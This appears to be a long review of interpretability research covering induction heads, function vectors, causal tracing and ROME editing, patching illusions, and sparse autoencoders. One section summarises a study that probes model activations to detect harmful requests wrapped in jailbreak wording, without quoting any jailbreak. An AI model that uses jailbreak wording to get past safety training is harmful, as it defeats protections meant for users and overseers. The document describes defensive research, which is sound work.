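*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and raise that token's output score. The narrow claim that such heads exist and copy is well supported. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small open models it covers. The best head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98, where a random head would score about 0.01. Switching off the best head impaired copying, but switching off the neurons in the same layer impaired it at least as much.

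### The broad claim

In-context learning means using information in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most of it, even in large models. Under this proposal, the heads also complete patterns whose parts are similar but not identical, as when a model translates a sentence by following an earlier version in another language.

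The evidence, much of it about timing, came from 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short window early in training, and over 75% of the final in-context learning appeared in the same window. One-layer models learned little from context. They can't form induction heads, because the circuit needs two heads in sequence. When the researchers changed the models so that a single head could use the previous token directly, one-layer models learned from context too, and deeper models did so earlier in training.

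In small models without neurons, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues gave examples instead. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that copied random tokens and also did something more abstract. One helped translate between English, French and German. Another helped label lines by type, such as "April frog" (a month and an animal), and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type.

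They graded the evidence themselves:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without neurons | Small models with neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" had no ablations for the large models, and it acknowledged that something else could explain why induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves. A model might learn during that period to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together.

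The field came to treat the hypothesis as more settled than that. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) described induction heads as widely considered the main driver of in-context learning.

### Function vector heads

Copying can't explain every way a model uses examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that carry a summary of the task, such as "name the capital".

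They first averaged each head's output over many prompts that demonstrated one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task, and ran the model again with one head's output replaced by its average. If the probability of the right answer rose, that head was carrying information about the task. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they selected the ten of its 448 heads with the largest effects. The sum of those heads' average outputs is the function vector.

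Adding this vector to a prompt with no examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only questions the model could answer with ten examples. The vector specifies the task, but other parts of the model still have to carry it out. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a function vector raised Gemma 2-2B's accuracy on completing ABA patterns from 1% to 86%. With nine heads that read out the answer switched off, accuracy with the vector was only 13%.

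Calling a function vector a "summary of the task" also slightly overstates what it is. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same task point in almost unrelated directions when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In one test, the researchers tried to make a model give the opposite of "salty". The antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, so it encoded the prompt format as well as the task.

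### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for both behaviours and took the top 2% for each. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. The two scores were still correlated. In most models, function vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked about as high by function vector score.

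This correlation complicates any ablation. When Yin and Steinhardt switched off the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy (accuracy on a task after a few examples in the prompt) fell more than when they switched off random heads, as earlier studies had found. But removing more of these heads also removed more function vector heads, so they repeated the ablation and spared any head in the top 2% by function vector score.

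They removed between 1% and 20% of each model's attention heads and tested the model on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than one billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally, so research on small models could easily have overstated the role of induction heads in large ones.

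A head gets a high function vector score by improving few-shot answers, so excluding the top scorers from the ablation also spares some of the induction heads most likely to matter for few-shot tasks. This can't explain the whole result, because in the seven models without overlap the exclusion changes nothing until the ablation goes beyond the top 2%. Yin and Steinhardt also used different tasks for selecting the heads and for testing the model. The experiment shows that copying random text does not by itself make a head important for few-shot learning, but it leaves open what the heads with both behaviours contribute.

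### Two measures with one name

Olsson and colleagues had not measured few-shot accuracy. They measured how much better a model predicts ordinary text late in a passage than early in it. The loss on a token is $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token, and their score, with the sign arranged so that higher is better, is

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

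averaged over many texts. They described both meanings of in-context learning in 2022, and chose this one because it did not depend on a choice of tasks. They expected the two to agree on average.

A hypothetical model shows how they can diverge. Suppose that 10% of tokens at position 50 repeat an earlier phrase, as do 30% at position 500. With its induction heads active, the model has a loss of 0.5 on repeated tokens and 2.5 on all others. The average loss is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.3 at position 50, and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.9 at position 500. Without induction heads, the loss is 2.5 on all tokens. Suppose also that removing the function vector heads raises the loss by 0.2 at every position, and that the few-shot task is naming capitals that do not appear in the prompt.

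| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Without induction heads | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 80% |
| Without function vector heads | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 20% |

Researchers would conclude that induction heads do all the in-context learning if they looked only at the token-loss difference, and none of it if they looked only at few-shot accuracy.

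The separation is less clean in real models, but it runs in the same direction. In models with more than 345 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. They think their results differ from earlier ones mainly because of the choice of measure. As with the indirect object circuit, the metric partly determined which components looked important. Yin and Steinhardt needed only public models to find this, and they thank Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2022 paper, for feedback.

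Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablation with exclusion in three models of about 3 billion parameters: a standard transformer, one that had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one that ran a block of layers twice. They found the same split in all three. Removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss difference.

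They also measured the loss at each position separately. Removing function vector heads raised it by similar amounts early and late in the text, so much of the damage cancels out in the token-loss difference. In the standard model, function vector heads mattered more than induction heads even for late tokens, so the difference understates their importance for predicting ordinary text too. In the other two models, however, induction heads mattered more for late tokens, and removing many of them hurt few-shot performance more than in the standard model. How engineers build a model therefore partly determines how much it depends on induction heads.

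### Where copying still helps

Copying from the prompt helps on some few-shot tasks. When a prompt contains film reviews labeled positive or negative, the right label for a new review usually appears among the examples. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) reports that removing induction heads hurts performance relatively more when the right label appears in the examples than when it does not. The average effect of removing these heads across many tasks therefore depends on how many of the tasks allow copying.

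Other ablations seem to give stronger evidence that induction heads matter for in-context learning. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer of a one-billion-parameter model. Its few-shot score fell by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% when they removed random heads. They did not exclude function vector heads from the ablation, so their result agrees with what Yin and Steinhardt found before making that exclusion. Sabry and Belz also tried to strengthen induction heads by adding short repeated sequences of random tokens to the training text. In their two smaller model sizes, induction heads then appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot performance did not reliably improve.

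A defender of the broad claim could reply that Olsson and colleagues always had looser pattern matching in mind as well as literal copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that fit this description, "concept induction heads", which copy the meaning of a whole word. In Llama-2-7b, removing them damaged translation but not the copying of nonsense. Removing the ordinary induction heads had the opposite effect, and the model then paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy.

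This supports the idea that models generalise copying, but weakens the claim about which heads do so. Olsson and colleagues gave examples of single heads that copied both tokens and meanings, whereas Feucht and colleagues found little overlap between the best heads for each. A test on random tokens would therefore miss many of the heads that copy meanings. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues studied, the strongest concept induction head was also the strongest function vector head.

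### A possible precursor

Induction heads might still matter during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at eight training checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined, and no head moved in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are a simpler, early version of function vector heads, though they note that some function vector heads never had high induction scores. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, well before function vector heads did, so function vector heads can't easily explain the earliest gains.

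They suggested testing the conjecture by removing induction heads during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, training a one-billion-parameter model without counting its errors on any token that an induction head could have predicted. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. A control model trained without counting errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so learning from fewer tokens did not cause the drop.

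The model still learned from examples. On 34 tasks that call for more than copying, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers excluded the right answer from the examples, it outscored the normal model, 22.1% to 15.1%. The ability emerged at about the same point in training in both models, and function vector heads still developed. The token-loss difference got worse over training, except when the researchers counted only tokens that copying could not predict.

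These results make it unlikely that models need the sudden appearance of many induction heads before they can learn tasks from examples. They don't rule out a smaller role for induction heads, because the training suppressed them without eliminating them. One head still scored above 80% on attending to the right token, compared with 12 in the normal model. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads lowered the score of the token they should have copied.

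## Locating facts in a model and editing them

Researchers have also tried to find where a model stores a single fact and to change it there. An edit that makes the model give a chosen new answer looks like stronger evidence of where the fact is stored than an ablation, because it is easier to break a system than to make it do something specific. This reasoning supported an influential account of how language models store facts.

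### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. To trace the fact behind "The Eiffel Tower is in", a researcher runs the model three times:

1. **Clean run.** The model receives the normal prompt and predicts "Paris". The researcher saves all its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower", and the probability of "Paris" falls.
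3. **Restored run.** The researcher adds the noise again, but puts back the saved activations at one token and one layer, then lets the model finish.

If the probability of "Paris" recovers, the restored activations carried information the model needed. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where that information passes.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original activations at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of the layers' neurons recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for their attention heads. They proposed that neurons in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention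 heads later copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

### Rewriting a fact

To test this account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the matrix $W$ that produces a layer's neuron output as a lookup table, in which a "key" for the subject retrieves a "value" containing facts about it. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME first computes the key $k$, the average activation of the layer's neurons at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" in various contexts. It then searches for a value $v$ that makes the model answer "Rome" without changing what kind of thing the model takes the tower to be. Finally, it changes the matrix:

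$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, so the tower's key now retrieves the new value. The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and including it keeps the effect on other keys small.

After Meng and colleagues edited facts in GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. When they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but its answer about another physicist's field did not change.

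Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and it generalized best to reworded prompts at about layer 18, close to the layers they had identified by tracing. They took this as confirmation that the middle layers store the facts.

### Does tracing predict where edits work?

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing predicts the best place to edit each individual fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to edit it at nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved:

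$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in this score, and adding the tracing result raised the share to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was near zero.

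ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL and a second dataset, though they tested only short factual prompts and no model larger than GPT-J.

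Each layer adds its output to a running total, so an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Suppose layers 16 to 20 raise the score of "Paris" by 5. An edit at layer 6 that raises the score of "Rome" by 10 changes the answer, even if the later layers still add 5 to "Paris". Hase and colleagues suggested that edits override stored facts in roughly this way, but they did not test the idea. Successfully editing a layer to hold a new answer therefore doesn't show that the layer held the old one.

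Tracing correctly suggested that the last token of the subject is a good place to edit, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in models that generate text by filling in masked words. But tracing shows where information passes through a model, which is not necessarily where an edit works best.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work on more models supports Hase and colleagues, yet *Moir* (2026) still uses causal tracing to justify its choice of layers. Some evidence supports doing so. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that edits to a model that handles both images and text succeeded 95.2% of the time in layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% in the last three layers. The advantage is small, and the last three layers are a weak alternative,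 since ROME did worst in the last layer of GPT-J.

Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced GPT-2 XL's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how they worded the prompt. They tried only a few prompts, so this shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### A route the model does not normally use

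Researchers often patch a single direction rather than a whole component, replacing only the part of the activations that lies along that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change a model's answer through a pathway that is normally dormant.

Imagine a layer with just two activations. The first is −1 for the Eiffel Tower and 1 for the Colosseum, but nothing later in the model uses it, so it is disconnected. The second is 0 for both buildings, so it is dormant, but later layers would favour "Rome" if it were positive. The model normally gets its answer from other components. A researcher now patches from the Colosseum prompt into the Eiffel Tower prompt:

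| What the researcher patches | Activations afterwards | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | Paris |
| First activation | (1, 0) | Paris |
| Second activation | (−1, 0) | Paris |
| Both activations | (1, 0) | Paris |
| The diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Rome |

Along the diagonal, the two prompts differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2, or (1, 1), to the original (−1, 0), giving (0, 1). The patch has switched on the dormant activation because the disconnected one differed between the prompts. The researcher might conclude that this layer stores the building's location, although patching the whole layer has no effect.

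Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the indirect object task. They searched the layer 8 neurons of GPT-2 small for a direction that carries the position of the names. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% once they removed the disconnected part. Patching all the neurons in the layer slightly increased the difference. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the search also fails a null baseline. But with the same method they also found a direction in the running total after layer 8 that kept nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part, so the method can find real representations too.

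They expect such directions to be common because a layer has many more neurons than outputs. In each MLP layer of GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons produce 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on the layer's output.

In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed facts in the same way. They also showed that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction. That intervention has almost no effect when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. This would explain why ROME works in layers that do not seem to store the fact. They don't object to an edit that uses a dormant pathway, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but it is a mistake to infer from the edit's success that the fact was in that layer.

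### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that the effect exists and is common, but reject the word "illusion". They point to a toy network from the original paper. The network copies its input to units 1 and 3, leaves unit 2 at zero, and outputs twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Makelov and colleagues treat unit 3 as the real pathway and the sum of units 1 and 2 as the illusory one.

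Wu and colleagues applied the test for an illusion to unit 3. Patching its value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When they removed the disconnected part of the unit's direction, the output reached only 1.8. That is 20% of the original change, so the test would classify this real pathway as an illusion.

The 20% figure depends on not rescaling the remaining direction to length 1, but Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale it. With rescaling, unit 3 and the supposedly illusory direction both keep their full effect. The test can't single out the real pathway in this network with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the axes swaps the two roles. They argue that in a real transformer, attention heads and neurons do different jobs, which makes some descriptions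 more natural than others.

The two groups also disagree about the evidence from real models. The patch in layer 8 changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components share the signal, and that three components with this much effect would reliably change the answer. Wu and colleagues' objection to the experiment on facts is harder to answer. Each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it may do no more than make the model answer "Rome".

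The dispute was cooperative. Geiger helped write parts of the original paper, and its three authors commented on the reply. They left open how often interventions on real models succeed through the wrong mechanism. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that interventions commonly push activations outside their natural range, which is harmless if the change doesn't affect the rest of the model.

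Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied the harmful cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. They then searched for a direction that controls whether a model writes "he" or "she". For the types of pathway that pushed single neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of the successful patches worked mainly through the planted pathways.

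Liu and Chen found that in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, but only when the researchers barred the search from using the genuine directions. These figures could be too low, because the method often misses pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

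### What an edit leaves unchanged

Before ROME, Damai Dai and colleagues claimed to locate facts in as few as two to five "knowledge neurons". *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar and found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing such neurons shifted the probabilities but changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often appears with plurals but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

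They found similar limits in ROME. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Meng and colleagues had already warned that an edit works in only one direction.

Newer editors share some of these limits. *SUIT* (2025) tested its own method and two other successors to ROME on 100 edits. The examples below, mostly from *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), suppose that a researcher has changed who the musician Prince's sibling is:

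| What the edited model should get right | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fact under another name (the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson) | 100% | 100% | 13.1% |
| A fact about the new answer (the profession of Prince's sibling) | 48.2% | 49.7% | 25.6% |
| The same fact by way of another one (the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A logical consequence (Prince is the new person's sibling) | 21.0% | 25.7% | 18.8% |
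| An unrelated fact about the subject (Prince's mother) | 59.7% | 50.0% | 22.0% |

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that a model edited to say either "X is Y" or "X is not Y" tended to answer "Y", even when asked what X is not. The researchers suspect that edits use shortcuts to the target word rather than changing what the model represents.

An edited fact can also emerge at an earlier layer than the original. When Benz and colleagues changed Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL, "Germany" became the leading candidate by layer 24. In the unedited model, the first sign of South Africa appeared among the top ten candidates at layer 39. This is a single example, but it fits the idea that the edit added a new route to an answer instead of replacing the stored fact.

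Whether an intervention works is therefore a separate question from whether the explanation behind it is correct, including for steering with sparse autoencoder latents. ROME can change an answer even if its account of storage is wrong, and tracing can correctly identify where information passes without showing where to edit. To test a claim about storage, researchers need a model in which they already know where the information is stored. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that remove knowledge from models, provides such a model by fixing which parameters will hold the information before the model is trained on it.

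## Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Researchers who edit a fact or extract a function vector first choose what to look for. A sparse autoencoder sorts a model's activations into thousands or millions of latents without labels, so researchers hoped it would also reveal properties nobody had thought to look for. Much of the field worked on the method from 2023 onwards. In early 2025 several groups compared it with ordinary methods on practical tasks, and the ordinary methods mostly did better.

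### Training a dictionary

Let $x$ be a model's activations at one token. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns $x$ into a much longer list of strengths, one for each latent, most of them zero. The second half, the decoder, gives each latent a direction and tries to rebuild $x$ from the active ones:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $b$ is a fixed starting point. Training reduces a loss with two parts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version, averaged over many tokens:

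$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Suppose that a layer has only two activations, with $x$ = (3, 4), that $b$ is zero, that $\lambda$ is 1 and that every direction has length 1:

| Active latents | Rebuilt activations | Error | Penalty | Loss |
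|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| (1, 0) at strength 3 and (0, 1) at strength 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) at strength 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

One latent for the combination incurs a smaller penalty than two latents that each cover one activation. If the combination is common, training tends to give it a latent of its own, which is how the method is supposed to find features spread over several neurons. The last row shows that the penalty also makes latents slightly too weak. Later designs limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their strength. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps only the $k$ strongest.

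The loss doesn't depend on what a latent means or whether the model uses it. Researchers usually assign meanings afterwards. As with neurons, a language model describes each latent from the passages that activate it most strongly, and the description's score depends on how well it predicts which new passages do so.

### Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge

Two Anthropic papers drew most of the attention. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the closest match responded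 to a mixture of non-English languages. A dictionary for a second transformer, trained from a different random seed, contained a very similar latent.

Bricken and colleagues chose these examples because they were easy to check, and acknowledged that they had found no satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues independently developed the approach at about the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

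The main worry was that the method would not work on large models. Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, using dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code, deception or flattery, which made the method attractive to people who worry about dangerous models. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that a model can represent lying without ever lying. Their dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

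They too lacked a direct measure of quality, so they used the training loss as a stand-in. Most evaluations between October 2023 and December 2024 relied on similar measures, such as reconstruction error, which nobody had shown to predict usefulness. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested eight designs published in that period on a practical task, detecting properties of a text from a model's activations. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

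### Harmful requests under new jailbreaks

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test on a task that matters outside interpretability. The task was to detect harmful requests even when a user adds a jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's safety training. The training prompts used four jailbreaks, and the out-of-distribution test used two others and prompts from new sources. The test also included requests that only looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

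The researchers compared a linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, with sparse probes that could use only a few latents. They expected the sparse probes to transfer better, because a probe with fewer inputs is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

Instead, the linear probe generalized better. Each detector's score was the chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. No single latent could fit the training prompts. Probes with about 20 latents fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

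Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations. On familiar prompts, it scored almost as well as a probe on the original activations, but on the new ones it scored about 0.05 lower. The autoencoder had therefore lost information that matters for recognising harmful intent.

This does not show why the sparse probes failed. The autoencoder may have missed the relevant features, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few features. Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe here. Before the comparison, they had also used latents to find and remove accidental patterns in their data, which probably helped the linear probe too.

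The team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. It said its own result alone would not have justified this decision, but other groups had found similar problems when using autoencoders to probe models, steer them and remove knowledge from them. It also suspected the field had invested too much in the method.

### Stronger baselines on 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They tested whether latents would help when there were few training examples, the classes were very unequal in size, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed in kind from the training data.

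Someone who tries many autoencoders may find one that wins by luck. To guard against this in the first two conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher who picks the method that does best on validation data and then scores it on separate test data. They did this once with five ordinary methods and once with autoencoder probes added. Adding the probes brought no meaningful improvement on average. In the other two conditions, they compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, the usual linear probe, and the autoencoder probe did no better.

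One latent, for the phrase "living room", failed because it responded to the English words rather than to the idea of a living room. It scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations.

Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed the alternatives on one dataset. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas ordinary probes often read only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the apparent advantage and then improved the baseline:

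| Comparison | Datasets on which the autoencoder probe won |
|---|---|
| Both methods read the last token | 2.2% |
| The autoencoder probe reads the whole prompt, the baseline reads the last token | 19.6% |
| Both methods can also read the whole prompt | 8.7% |

Most of the sparse autoencoders' advantage came from reading more of the text. They still won some comparisons, and Kantamneni and colleagues present their study as one careful data point rather than an argument against the whole approach.

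### Steering with latents

A direction that detects a property badly might still be good for changing a model's output. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both uses on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. For steering, a method had to make a model bring a concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is

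$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

and it is zero if any grade is zero. An answer with grades 2, 1 and 2 scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. This stops a method from scoring well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. The averages were:

| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (maximum = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
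| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means is a very simple method that subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The autoencoder did worse than this method on both tasks, but most steering methods did badly, and the linear probe steered worse than the autoencoder. Wu and colleagues themselves developed ReFT-r1, the best of the methods that steer by a single direction.

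Each concept in the test was the automatic description of a latent, so a latent with a wrong description was unlikely to do well. Wu and colleagues accept that this explains part of the poor result. Choosing latents with labelled examples instead raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the original failures came from wrong descriptions. Even then, the latents barely outperformed a classifier that only counts words (0.914), and steering with them did not improve.

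In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled latents by matching them to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". For several forums, the best-matched latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting. But they did not train LoRA on the new concepts, and it might have done better on those than on the old ones, as prompting did. The rebuttal shows that bad labels had made latents look less capable than they are. But anyone who has labelled examples can also train a probe or fine-tune the model, so relying on such examples gives up much of the reason for using an autoencoder.

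Autoencoders with more interpretable latents tend to be better at steering models, but the relationship is weak. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 autoencoders on three models and ranked them by how accurate their latents' descriptions were and by how well they steered. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's next-token predictions. Steering improved by about half over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation with interpretability disappeared.

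### Random weights and partly random dictionaries

The practical tests leave open whether the descriptions of latents are accurate accounts of the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing autoencoders trained on Pythia models with autoencoders trained on copies of the same models with random weights. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The descriptions often scored about as well for the random copies, especially in the larger models. Bricken and colleagues had found a difference between trained and random models in a similar test in 2023, but they used a one-layer transformer.

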